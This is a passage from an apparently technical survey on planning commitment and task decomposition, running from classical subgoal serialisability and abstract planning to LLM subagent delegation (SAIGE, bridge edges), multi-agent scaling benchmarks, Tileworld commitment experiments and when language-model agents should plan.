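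## How far subgoals can be solved separately

The bird and the background don't match because each delegate made a choice that affected the other's work. Planning researchers first encountered this problem in single agents, where achieving one subgoal can undo another. An agent can safely settle a subgoal early, or delegate it, only if the rest of the work won't require changing the result.

### Orders that work and orders that don't

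In 1987, Richard Korf divided sets of subgoals into three classes. Subgoals are **independent** if each action brings the agent closer to, or further from, only one of them. The agent can then find the shortest plan for each subgoal separately and join these plans in any order to get the shortest overall plan. Building two towers from separate piles of blocks is an example.

Subgoals are **serialisable** if the agent can achieve them one at a time, in some order, without undoing any. Suppose blocks A, B and C are all on the table, and the agent wants A on B and B on C. It can put B on C and then A on B. The opposite order fails because B can't move while A is on top of it.

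Subgoals are **non-serialisable** if no order lets the solver achieve them all without undoing earlier ones, even temporarily. Korf's example was a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, with a separate subgoal for putting each small piece in its place. Every method he knew of temporarily displaced pieces that were already in place.

Serialisable subgoals vary widely in difficulty, so Anthony Barrett and Daniel Weld divided the class in 1994. Subgoals are trivially serialisable if every order works. For example, a driver can deliver five parcels in any order without undoing a delivery, but the subgoals aren't independent because the order affects the length of the route. Subgoals are laboriously serialisable if some orders work but a planner may easily pick one that doesn't. A tower of ten blocks has nine "on" subgoals, which can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and only the order from the bottom up works.

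The class can also depend on the kind of plan the agent builds. In the Sussman anomaly, where C starts on top of A, an agent can put B on C first and never undo it, but only if it has already moved C to the table. The subgoal "B on C" doesn't require that move. If an agent can add steps only at the end of its plan and starts with the one-step plan of putting B on C, it can't finish without undoing that subgoal. A causal-link planner can start with the same plan and still avoid this, because it can insert the missing move at the front.

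The tutorial slide *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* defines two subgoals as trivially serialisable relative to a class of plans if a planner can extend every plan in that class for one subgoal into a plan for both. Plans with more commitments are easier to process but harder to extend. The slide therefore recommends choosing the planner that commits as much as possible while keeping most of the problems trivially serialisable. This is a sensible compromise between early and late commitment, but it requires knowing what kinds of problems will arise.

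Some evidence suggests that combining subgoals is harder than achieving them individually. *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, by Lipovetzky and Geffner, defines a number called width that limits how hard a problem can be. Many standard test domains have a small width when the goal is a single fact, so a planner can provably solve such problems quickly. Most of the test problems ask for several facts at once. The paper's planner handles these by using the same simple search both to order the facts and to achieve each one.

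### Checking an outline before filling it in

An agent can safely settle the outline of a plan before the details if the domain has what Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang called the downward refinement property in 1994. The property holds when, for every solvable problem, the agent can fill in the details of any abstract solution without changing its outline. For example, a driver might choose a sequence of cities first and then the roads between them. The property holds if every leg that the outline allows has a usable road. If one leg crosses a desert with no petrol station, the driver may discover this only when filling in the details, and will have to go back and choose different cities.

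Small failure rates add up when an agent plans at several levels of detail. If it uses six levels, and 90% of the plans at each level can be worked out at the next, only about 59% of its outlines can be worked out through all five steps to the most detailed level.

*Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination* (Clement, Durfee and Barrett, 2007) describes a way to tell in advance which outlines are safe. The method gives each abstract task a summary of everything it might need or change, however the agent carries it out. Each entry marks a condition as "must" if it applies in every version of the task and "may" if it applies in only some. It also records whether the condition applies at the start, at the end, throughout, or only at some point. A program computes the summaries from the bottom of the hierarchy up, starting from the conditions of the simplest actions.

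The running example is a factory with three managers. To make part H, the production manager has to make part G from parts A and B on machine M1 or M2, and then make H from G on M2. The facilities manager has to service both machines, which nobody else can use during servicing. The inventory manager has to move other parts to the dock and the storage bins. All three share two transport vehicles.

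According to the summary of "produce H", the plan must have part A at the start, may need M1 at some point, and must deliver H at the end. The production and inventory managers send summaries like this to the facilities manager, who looks for an arrangement of the three plans that can't fail. One such arrangement is for the facilities manager to service the machines first, the production manager to go next, and the inventory manager to go last. Clement and colleagues call this relation CanAnyWay because the plans succeed however the managers fill in the details, so the production manager can still choose later which machine makes G.

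The disadvantage is that only one manager works at a time. If the production manager doesn't want to wait, the facilities manager checks whether the plans can overlap. CanAnyWay no longer holds, but the weaker relation MightSomeWay does, which means that some versions of the plans may fit together. The facilities manager then asks for summaries of the parts of "produce H" and looks for a closer fit. For example, the production manager might make G on M1 while M2 is being serviced, and then move to M2. The managers save time, but the production manager has to commit to M1.

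The summaries are deliberately incomplete. Every version of "produce H" uses M2, but the summary lists a free M2 only as something the plan may need. To establish that the plan must have it, the program would have to examine how different choices combine, which is much of the planning work the summaries are supposed to save.

Clement and colleagues show that summaries can speed up planning by as much as a double exponential if the managers can settle everything at an abstract level, if the summaries are shorter at higher levels than at lower ones, or if some ways of carrying out a task cause fewer conflicts than others. If none of these conditions holds, the summaries bring no benefit and can add computation and messages.

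The method lets each delegate choose how to do its task without disrupting anyone else's work, which simply dividing up the tasks does not ensure. However, it relies on a library that lists every way of doing each task, with the conditions and effects of each. A factory can have such a library, but nobody can list every way a language model might draw a bird, so an orchestrator of language models has no comparable guarantee that its subtasks will fit together.

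### Where early and late commitment won in classical planning

By the mid-1990s, many researchers thought that delaying decisions about the order of actions was the best general strategy. In 1995, Veloso and Stone's *FLECS* presented a planner that could either delay these decisions or make them early. FLECS works backwards from the goal and keeps a simulated state of the world. In each round, it can either "subgoal", by picking an unmet condition and an action to achieve it, or "apply" an action it has already picked. Applying an action updates the simulated state and places that action before all those not yet applied. A switch sets which of the two FLECS tries first, and the setting can change in the middle of a problem.

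Suppose a planner has to deliver several parcels with three vans. If it applies each trip as soon as possible, it can always track where the vans are and pick the nearest one for the next parcel. If it delays, it may choose vans badly, but it can consider all the trips before ordering them and avoid sending one van to two places at once. Veloso and Stone found more generally that applying actions early was better when the hard part was choosing among actions, and delaying was better when the steps interfered with one another. Neither strategy was best throughout the domains they designed to test this.

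David Joslin and Martha Pollack's planner, Descartes, could postpone choosing actions and deciding how to remove threats, as well as ordering steps. Their experiments, published in 1996, showed that planners could benefit from delaying more decisions than they usually did, but that delaying every decision was inefficient.

The state-searching planners that later overtook both kinds don't explicitly commit to goals. *The Value of Goal Commitment in Planning* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) lets them do so by rewriting each planning problem so that every action that achieves a goal also has a "commit" version. Once the planner uses the commit version, it can't use any action that would undo that goal. In a block-stacking problem, for example, the planner can lock a block in place once it is in its final position. The ordinary version of the action remains available, so every solvable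 problem is still solvable.

Pozanco and colleagues tried this on 1,816 problems from 64 domains. They used LAMAF, a planner that had won the speed category of the latest international planning competition, and allowed 15 minutes for each problem. LAMAF solved 1,593 of the original problems and 1,521 of the rewritten ones. The overall difference is small, but some domains changed a great deal:

| Domain | Problems | Solved without locks | Solved with locks |
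|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 20 | 11 | 18 |
| Storage | 30 | 19 | 21 |
| Parcprinter (2011) | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Parking (2011) | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| GED | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Commitment did better on plan quality. The rewritten problems scored higher than the originals in 30 domains and lower in 21. In block stacking, LAMAF solved all 35 problems with or without locks, but some of the plans it found with locks cost only a fifth as much. In Openstacks the plans improved but took slightly longer to find, and in Visitall they got worse.

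An agent that locks a goal risks having to undo it to achieve the remaining goals. Pozanco and colleagues also counted how many commitments LAMAF tried for each one it kept in the final plan. When it tried fewer than ten, locks sped up 163 problems and failed to speed up 149. When it tried ten or more, locks sped up 66 and slowed down 1,438. These counts add up to all 1,816 problems, so they must include some that LAMAF never solved, but they still show that locks rarely helped when LAMAF abandoned many commitments.

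### Bridge edges

Language-model agents rarely have a list of actions with exact preconditions and effects, so nobody can work out in advance whether their subgoals are serialisable. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, look instead at which steps of a task rely on which earlier steps. They treat a completed run as a graph. Each step, consisting of an observation o and an action a, is a node. There is a link from step i to a later step t if removing step i from the agent's history H makes the action at step t worth noticeably less:

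Qₜ(aₜ | oₜ, Hₜ \ {xᵢ}) < Qₜ(aₜ | oₜ, Hₜ) − δ.

Here Q is the agent's expected return from the action, and δ is a threshold that excludes trivial differences. Yuan and colleagues used a more practical test in their case studies. They asked whether later work would fail or need a retry without the earlier step's output.

A **bridge edge** is a link whose removal splits the graph into two parts. Suppose the workshop agent spends several steps choosing a hall, and the catering work needs only the address from those steps. The link that carries the address is then a bridge, and the agent can delegate the catering. If the caterer also needs details of the hall's kitchen, which the agent looked up in a different step, two links connect the parts and neither is a bridge. Cutting every bridge in a run divides it into subtasks, and Yuan and colleagues prove that these always form a tree.

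They use the graph to calculate how much context the agents have to carry. Let c(x) be the cost of keeping step x in context. For a subtask with T steps, the total is

C = Σₜ Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹤ₜ₎ c(xᵢ) + Σ₍ₚ,ᵩ₎ c(xₚ) · (T − q + 1).

The first part counts the subtask's own history, which grows with every step. The second counts the results that come in from other subtasks over bridges. A result from step p of another subtask enters this one at step q, and the agent keeps it from then on.

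In a run of ten steps where each step adds one unit to the agent's history, a single agent carries nothing at the first step, one unit at the second and nine at the tenth, for a total of 45. If a bridge divides the run into two halves of five steps, each handled by a separate agent, each agent's own history adds up to 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. If the second agent needs the result from the first half immediately, it carries one extra unit for five steps, so the total is 10 + 10 + 5 = 25. If it needs the result only at its last step, the total is 21.

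Yuan and colleagues prove that a correct split at a bridge never increases this total, because a single agent's history would include the same result during the later steps, along with everything else from the first half.

The same arithmetic shows that saving context doesn't require a bridge. If the second agent needs k results from the first half throughout its work, the total is 20 + 5k. With three results that is 35, compared with 45 for a single agent, and the saving disappears only when the second agent needs all five. The stronger reason to wait for a bridge is that the orchestrator then has only one result to pass on, so it is less likely to leave something out. The formula omits the effort of writing a brief and assumes that a single agent never compresses its history.

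### SAIGE

A real agent has to decide where to split before the graph is complete. Yuan and colleagues propose a method called SAIGE, short for Semantic-Aware Incremental Graph Evolution, which makes the decision during the work:

1. After a step, SAIGE estimates which later steps will need its result.
2. If exactly one will, it checks whether that link is a bridge in the graph as it stands.
3. If so, it creates a subagent for the work on the far side of the link, and the main agent waits for it to finish.
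4. If the subagent fails, SAIGE records the failure and tries again, up to a fixed limit.
5. If there is no bridge, the main agent continues on its own.

Each agent stores its result when it finishes, and other agents retrieve it only at the step where they need it. The main agent waits, so this design saves no time through parallel work. The expected benefit is a shorter history for each agent.

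Yuan and colleagues compared SAIGE with a single agent and three other multi-agent methods on four benchmarks, allowing at most four agents. Terminal Bench 2.1 consists of command-line tasks, and NL2Repo asks for a whole code repository from a written specification. Deep Research Bench II tests research reports, and AgentIF-OneDay tests everyday assistant work. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the scores were:

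| Benchmark | Single agent | Other multi-agent methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

On the two coding benchmarks, SAIGE roughly matched a single agent, and every other multi-agent method did worse than the single agent. On the other two benchmarks, SAIGE did best, with a large lead on everyday tasks. The pattern was similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose score on AgentIF-OneDay rose from 62.3 with one agent to 74.4 with SAIGE. These results fit both Cognition's caution about dividing coding work and Anthropic's success with dividing research.

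The savings in context were much smaller than the ideal case suggests. On AgentIF-OneDay, DeepSeek's agents read 185 million tokens with SAIGE and 189 million without it. On Terminal Bench they read slightly more with SAIGE. They also wrote more with SAIGE on every benchmark, and on Deep Research Bench II their output rose from 7 million tokens to 20 million. SAIGE's higher scores must therefore come mostly from something other than using fewer tokens in total. SAIGE may have helped because, in Yuan and colleagues' analysis of failed runs, single agents on research and everyday tasks often lost track of the work as their history grew and stopped before they had finished.

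Allowing more agents helped only up to a point. On AgentIF-OneDay, the score rose from 62.5 with a limit of two agents to 71.8 with four, then fell to 64.0 with six. Letting subagents create their own subagents also lowered the score. With four agents, one extra level reduced it to 66.4 and a second to 63.2. On Deep Research Bench II, six agents scored slightly lower than four and read more than twice as many tokens.

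Yuan and colleagues hypothesize that four was best because the tasks in AgentIF-OneDay have 2.82 bridges on average. This fits, since cutting that many links in a tree leaves 3.82 parts. The best number may differ in other settings. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in groups of about eight, though the group's total token use kept rising as more agents joined.

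A missed link caused one failure, in which agents had to compile the game Doom to run on a supplied virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own memory layout. The predicted graph left out the link between that layout and the game's compiler settings, so one agent compiled the game without knowing the layout. Another agent ran it, saw it crash and asked for a new version, but the first agent kept adjusting settings unrelated to the problem. A single agent might have misread the layout, but it would at least have had the information in its history.

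### Tests on more kinds of work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system. In an independent system, agents work separately and a program joins their answers. A centralised system has an orchestrator, a decentralised system lets the agents talk to each other, and a hybrid system does both. The study covers 260 combinations across six benchmarks and nine models from 2025, with the same tools and a matched computing budget.

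On financial analysis, a centralised system had an average success rate of 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read the news about a merger while others read the company filings and assessed the effects on operations. On PlanCraft, a test of crafting in Minecraft, every multi-agent system did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. The centralised system assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work to do.

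The two benchmarks have almost the same score on Kim and colleagues' measure of complexity, 0.41 and 0.42, so complexity can't explain the difference. They attribute the difference to how well the tasks divide. This is plausible and agrees with Yuan and colleagues' account, but Kim and colleagues inferred it from reading the agents' records. Their statistical model has no direct measure of how far a task can be divided.

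They also propose a simpler rule, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fits software engineering, where a single agent solved 52% of the tasks and every multi-agent system did slightly worse. It is less reliable for office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time but a decentralised system improved on this by 5.6%, and for command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time, well below the threshold, but adding an orchestrator lowered the rate by 19%.

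Kim and colleagues' full model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, compared with 54% for a model that used only the language model's general ability. It predicted success rates much less accurately, accounting for about 37% of their variation. It may therefore help a designer choose between arrangements, but it can't reliably predict how well the chosen one will do.

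*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models can recognise when to delegate. Its 166 tasks come from settings such as course management, online retail and academic research. Each task has a recommended delegation plan, which calls for subagents in 89 tasks and none in the other 77.

Models differed widely in how often they delegated. GPT-5.6-Sol delegated in 93.5% of the tasks where the benchmark recommended against it. MiniMax-M3 did so in only 9%, but it also failed to delegate in 80% of the tasks where the benchmark recommended it. Kimi-K3 also delegated fairly sparingly, missing about half of the recommended cases, and it was the only model that gained in every respect. Across the whole benchmark, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points and its cost fell by $0.40 per task, while GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell and its cost rose by $4.20 per task.

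In the most informative test, Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the recommended plans, so it didn't have to decide for itself when to delegate. It then delegated in nearly all the right tasks and almost none of the wrong ones, but its success rate on the delegated tasks was about the same as when it worked alone. Judging by their indices, it needed about 13% fewer steps than when working alone, by a measure meant to reflect the time saved through parallel work, and cost about 3.2 times as much. Knowing when to delegate therefore made this model faster but no more successful. This result also raises doubts about the recommended plans, because the annotators wrote them on the assumption that parallel work and separate contexts would help.

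Ding and colleagues then compared every run in which delegation was available with a run by the same model working alone. The option to delegate helped in 625 cases and did harm in 703. In 305 of the helpful cases, the main agent never used a subagent. They think the instructions about delegation sometimes led a model to a better solution of its own, and ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of these cases. Either way, delegation itself helped in fewer than 625 cases. Where subagents did help, they mostly kept bulky material out of the main agent's context or worked in parallel. In more than half of the cases where the option turned a success into a failure, a subagent's mistake carried over into the final result.

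### Links that appear only afterwards

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be certain of the true bridges only after it finishes the task, so each earlier split relies on a prediction about later steps. On AgentIF-OneDay, they compared each method's splits with bridges they had marked afterwards. With DeepSeek, SAIGE scored 0.66 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of predicted bridges that were real with the share of real bridges that SAIGE found.

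One rival method had a similar F1 to SAIGE but scored 59.9 on the tasks, compared with SAIGE's 71.8. Yuan and colleagues think this is because the two methods made different types of mistakes. SAIGE predicted fewer bridges that didn't exist, and across all the runs, avoiding false bridges correlated more strongly with better results than finding every real one did. That would favor keeping work together when in doubt. But SAIGE also differs in how its agents share results. Its score fell to 66.2 without retrieval on demand, so better predictions can't be the whole explanation.

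The graph also describes only one way of doing a task, and another way may have different links. If the workshop agent books a hall and then a caterer, the catering depends on the hall, but if it books a conference hotel that supplies lunch, there is no separate catering subtask. A finished run can therefore show that one solution was hard to divide, but not that every solution would have been. Yuan and colleagues' detailed evidence that coding is more tightly connected than everyday work includes one coding run and one everyday run. Both were done by a single agent that had no reason to keep its steps separate.

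One experiment tested how much it matters to wait for these links to appear, using a version of SAIGE that fixed the whole graph before starting work. On AgentIF-OneDay, this version scored 68.9 with four agents, about three points less than the version that built the graph as it went. With two agents, the fixed version was ahead, 64.2 to 62.5. On Deep Research Bench II, where the tasks are more alike, the two versions were almost level with four agents, at 55.0 and 55.2. A delegator that has done many similar tasks may therefore lose little by deciding how to divide the work at the start.

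## How much changes and what a wrong guess costs

Deciding a lot at the start is riskier when the facts change during the work, or when a wrong guess does lasting damage. Researchers have measured these effects since the early 1990s, first in Tileworld, a simulated grid, and more recently with language models.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a testbed in which a simulated robot fills holes by bringing tiles to them, avoiding obstacles on the way. Objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets, so a hole can vanish while the robot is on its way there. The experimenter also chooses the rules the robot uses to decide when to think and when to act, and can test the same rules in worlds that change slowly or quickly.

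Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld to compare three degrees of commitment. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity, and a normal agent fell in between. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long the agent took to make a plan. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score available.

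Bold agents did better when planning was slow, because a cautious agent then spent much of its time making plans it barely used. When planning was quick and the world changed fast, cautious agents did better. Kinny and Georgeff also tried bold agents that reacted to a few selected events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for. These agents did better than bold agents that ignored everything until the end of the plan, and they didn't have to replan after each step. The override mechanism in Bratman and colleagues' 1988 design has the same purpose.

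Pollack's group repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. In the original, filling holes was the only top-level goal and every way of filling a given hole scored the same, so the agent had little to deliberate about. The new version gave extra points for tiles that matched the hole's shape, and added stockpiles to build and a limited supply of fuel, which ran down faster when the agent carried more tiles. They tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to assess every change it noticed.

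The most committed agent scored higher at every rate of change, though not by an enormous amount. Its lead was clearest at middling rates. The t statistic, which compares a difference with the random variation in the scores, was 1.1 in the slowest world, 7.0 at a rate of 20 and 0.7 in the fastest world, at a rate of 60. The difference was not statistically significant at either extreme. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because an agent could sometimes complete every task whatever its policy. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything.

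Pollack explains the middle of the curve by two problems that grow with the rate of change. The first is reasoning overhead. A faster-changing world presents more options to think about and leaves less time to act on them, so ignoring some of them saves more. The second is missed opportunities, since an agent that can complete only a small share of its tasks loses more by overlooking a good one. Commitment reduces the first problem but worsens the second. Past a certain point in either direction, making the agent more committed didn't help, and making it less committed did no further harm.

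### A policy that adjusts itself

A designer who picks a bold or cautious policy in advance needs to know how fast the world will change. Schut and Wooldridge compared both policies with an adaptive agent that decided when to reconsider. In their Tileworld, a 20 × 20 grid, the agent could see every hole and only had to walk to them. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 ticks of the world's clock. They varied "dynamism", the speed of the world relative to the agent, from 1 to 80, and ran each test 25 times.

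The adaptive agent knew how often holes tended to appear, but not when or where the next one would. It kept walking towards its chosen hole if

distance to the hole < average distance to a square ÷ number of new holes expected since it last deliberated.

Suppose the average distance to a square is nine moves and the agent expects that three new holes have appeared. One of them is likely to be fairly close, so the agent reconsiders unless the hole it is heading for is less than three moves away.

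When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one in slow worlds, but the cautious agent did better once dynamism reached about 28. At that speed, a hole lasts only about 9 to 34 of the agent's moves, and crossing the grid can take 19 moves. A bold agent that doesn't reconsider its plan along the way will therefore often walk to a hole that has disappeared. The adaptive agent beat both at every speed.

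Slower planning changed the ranking again. When each plan took four time steps, the cautious agent's performance fell most, because it made a new plan after every move. The adaptive agent made far fewer moves than the bold one but was only about as effective, perhaps partly because its rule compares distances without subtracting the time that planning takes. It also reconsidered more often when planning was slower, because more holes could appear while it was making each plan. That makes sense as a response to stale information, but it adds more planning when each plan already takes longer.

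Pollack's results showed no such reversal. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Pollack's least committed agent lost time whenever it reasoned, while Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent overtook the bold one most clearly when planning took no time. Their scales also measure different things, so a rate of 20 in one study doesn't correspond to 20 in the other.

### Guessing an unseen floor plan

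Unlike a Tileworld agent, a language-model agent often deals with facts that stay the same but that it can't see. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how far such an agent should plan beyond what it knows.

The conservative agents used only facts from the task description or their own observations. They planned as far as those facts allowed, perhaps only into the next unexplored room, then looked around and extended the plan. The aggressive agents guessed every missing fact and planned all the way to the goal. They replanned only when the environment rejected an action, and they continued from where they were instead of starting again.

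Huang and colleagues built each kind in two forms. In the planner form, the language model writes the actions itself. The conservative planner works like ReAct, and the aggressive one works like Erdogan and colleagues' Plan-and-Act. In the formaliser form, the model describes the problem in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and a classical planner works out the actions. An aggressive formaliser writes its guesses into the description as facts.

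The main test was Coin Collector, with 100 problems of nine rooms each. The agent knows which room it is in and which room contains the coin, but not how the rooms connect. The shortest route averages about three moves. Nobody can work out where room 3 is from common sense, so Huang and colleagues gave some aggressive agents ten statistics about the floor plans, for example that room 3 is directly west of room 8 in 83% of cases. The conservative agents did not receive these, because choosing a room based on a statistic would be a guess.

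All the planners solved 99% or 100% of the problems. They differed in how often the environment rejected an action and in how many times they had to call the language model. Each cell gives the average number of failed attempts per problem, followed by the number of model calls:

| Planner | DeepSeek-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.03; 4.23 | 0.09; 4.43 | 0.00; 4.45 |
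| Aggressive, no statistics | 3.10; 4.09 | 2.69; 3.68 | 2.61; 3.61 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.47; 2.47 | 1.51; 2.51 | 1.62; 2.62 |
| Hybrid, with statistics | 1.01; 2.71 | 1.09; 2.90 | 1.06; 2.99 |

With statistics, the aggressive planners made just over 40% fewer calls than the conservative ones. Without statistics, they made 3% to 19% fewer calls and ran into about three walls per problem. Both the savings and the failures increased on longer routes. When the coin was two moves away, aggressive planners without statistics failed 1.9 times and saved 0.2 calls on average. When it was five or six moves away, they failed 4.2 times and saved 1.4 calls.

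Huang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The aggressive agents with statistics made guesses and also had more information than the conservative ones. An agent that used the statistics only to choose which room to explore next might have saved many of the same calls without assuming a whole route, but nobody tested one.

### What a failed move would have to cost

In Coin Collector, a rejected move leaves the agent where it was, so a wrong guess uses only another model call, which the table already counts. Suppose each failed attempt also does damage equivalent to f model calls. With DeepSeek-Flash, the total in model calls is then 2.47 + 1.47f for the aggressive planner with statistics and 4.23 + 0.03f for the conservative planner. The two totals are equal when f is about 1.2.

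| DeepSeek-Flash planner | f = 0 | f = 1 | f = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 4.1 | 7.2 | 19.6 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 2.5 | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Hybrid, with statistics | 2.7 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

For the other two models, the break-even point with statistics is between 1.1 and 1.4 calls. Without statistics, it is about 0.3 calls for those models and 0.05 for DeepSeek-Flash, so guessing is worthwhile only if the penalty for a mistake is close to zero. Statistics therefore make guessing much more attractive, but only when the penalty is modest. Guessing would not be worthwhile if a mistake meant losing a non-refundable train ticket, which costs far more than a call to a language model.

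Huang and colleagues similarly recommend aggressive planning when the agent has reliable knowledge and failures are easy to undo, such as when navigating a familiar website, and conservative planning for tasks like laboratory procedures. They haven't tested this advice in either setting.

The hybrid in the tables starts aggressively and turns conservative after a set number of failures. With statistics, it failed about 30% less often than the aggressive planner and made between 10% and 16% more calls. For DeepSeek-Flash, it had the lowest combined total of calls and failures if each failure counts as between about 0.5 and 1.6 calls. Without statistics, the hybrid had little advantage. DeepSeek-Flash then made almost exactly as many calls with it as with conservative planning, but failed 1.7 times per problem instead of almost never. In another version, the model could choose whether to be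 aggressive, and with statistics it behaved almost exactly like an aggressive planner.

### Household tasks and other exceptions

The second test used a simplified version of the household simulator ALFWorld. The agent had to move an object from one of five rooms to a particular place in another, without knowing how the rooms connected or where anything was. Huang and colleagues supplied no statistics, but they arranged the rooms realistically, so a model could use general knowledge, such as what people keep in a kitchen.

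The planners followed the earlier pattern. Qwen3.8-27B failed 0.14 times per problem when conservative and 2.67 times when aggressive, but the aggressive version made 38% fewer calls. DeepSeek-Flash failed 1.33 times when conservative and 2.83 times when aggressive, and the aggressive version made 33% fewer calls. Gemini-3-Flash was an exception because its conservative planner both failed less and made slightly fewer calls. Huang and colleagues could afford to test that model on only ten ALFWorld problems, so this may be chance.

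The formalisers did much worse, and for two of the three models conservatism didn't reduce failures. With DeepSeek-Flash, the conservative formaliser solved 63% of the household problems, with 11.6 failures and 24.4 calls per problem. The aggressive one solved 75%, with 10.7 failures and 12.3 calls. Qwen3.8-27B's conservative formaliser solved slightly more than its aggressive one (30% against 26%), but it failed more often along the way and made almost three times as many calls. Huang and colleagues attribute the many failures to the difficulty of the domain.

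In Coin Collector, Huang and colleagues traced each formaliser's failures to a cause. DeepSeek-Flash's conservative formaliser failed 1.59 times per problem, far more than the matching planner, but 1.52 of those failures came from not updating the agent's location in its description. Only wrong assumptions result from committing early, and the conservative formalisers almost never made any. An agent that postpones every guess can therefore still fail by mishandling what it already knows. Qwen3.8-27B solved only about three quarters of the problems in either form, mostly because it wrote PDDL that the classical planner couldn't use.

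### Likely facts that models treated as certain

Huang and colleagues also checked where the aggressive formalisers' guesses came from. The models took more of their assumed connections from the statistics when given them, and relied most on those with the highest percentages. The researchers conclude that the models treated likely facts almost as if they were certain.

This evidence alone doesn't show a serious fault, because the PDDL that these formalisers wrote couldn't record that a connection is 83% likely, and a formaliser that has to guess should choose the likelier option. But a plan that needs several such guesses is more likely to be wrong. A route with three connections, each independently 83% likely, is right only 57% of the time.

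Two other results are more worrying. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes wrote down a likely connection after observing that it wasn't there. When it had the statistics, its failures from contradicting known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem, although the other two models showed no such increase. Huang and colleagues also gave the agents some problems with the complete floor plan, which made the statistics useless. Adding the statistics still reduced the success rate of DeepSeek-Flash's aggressive formaliser from 100% to 94%, and of Gemini-3-Flash's from 98% to 91%. Most of the new failures came from contradicting a connection stated in the description.

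Huang and colleagues tested only perfectly accurate statistics, which they calculated from the test problems themselves. A model that keeps relying on a statistic when its own observations contradict it would presumably do worse if the statistic were wrong, but nobody knows by how much. The 40% saving is therefore what an agent can gain with unusually good information.

### Planning at every step, sometimes or never

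Both kinds of agent in Coin Collector had a fixed rule for when to make a new plan. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) varied how often a language model planned, then trained a model to decide when to plan. Their two main environments were a graph search in which the agent could see only nearby nodes, and Crafter, a game like a two-dimensional Minecraft in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and defends itself against monsters.

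They first tested Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, without extra training. It did best in both environments when it planned at intervals. In Crafter, it scored higher when it planned every four steps than when it never planned. When it planned at every step, it scored barely higher than when it never planned and used 69 times as many tokens.

| Agent in Crafter | When it planned | Reward | Tokens written |
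|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B model, no extra training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B model, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B model, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B model, reinforcement learning only | When it chose to | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B model, examples then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
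| 8B model, examples then reinforcement learning | When it chose to | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Paglieri and colleagues attribute the poor results of constant planning to instability. Each new plan may be flawed in a different way, so the agent keeps changing direction. Lost time can't be the cause, because the game stops while the agent thinks. In the graph search, they counted how often an agent returned to the node it had been on two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step did this most, and it reached its target less often than agents that planned at longer intervals. Agents that never planned also doubled back a lot, so having a plan does seem to keep an agent on course. Longer histories may also have hurt constant planning by drawing the model's attention away from important details.

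The best planning interval differed between models. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, got steadily worse in Crafter the more it planned. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the graph search when it planned once or not at all, perhaps because the task was easy for it. In Crafter, it did badly when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the plan marker with markers from its own training, so some of its poor results may have come from the format rather than the constant planning.

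Telling a model to plan "only when necessary" didn't work reliably, since models tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained the 8B model in two stages. They first trained it on 1,024 games in which the 70B model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for doing well in the game. The resulting agent slightly outscored the best untrained 70B agent while using 85% fewer tokens. Without the example games, an agent that was free to plan did worse than one that never planned.

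Reinforcement learning also seems to have improved the agent's timing. The median gap between plans grew from 12 steps to 14. According to another language model acting as judge, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16%, and dropped 41%, up from 35%, for a good reason such as a monster or a shortage of food.

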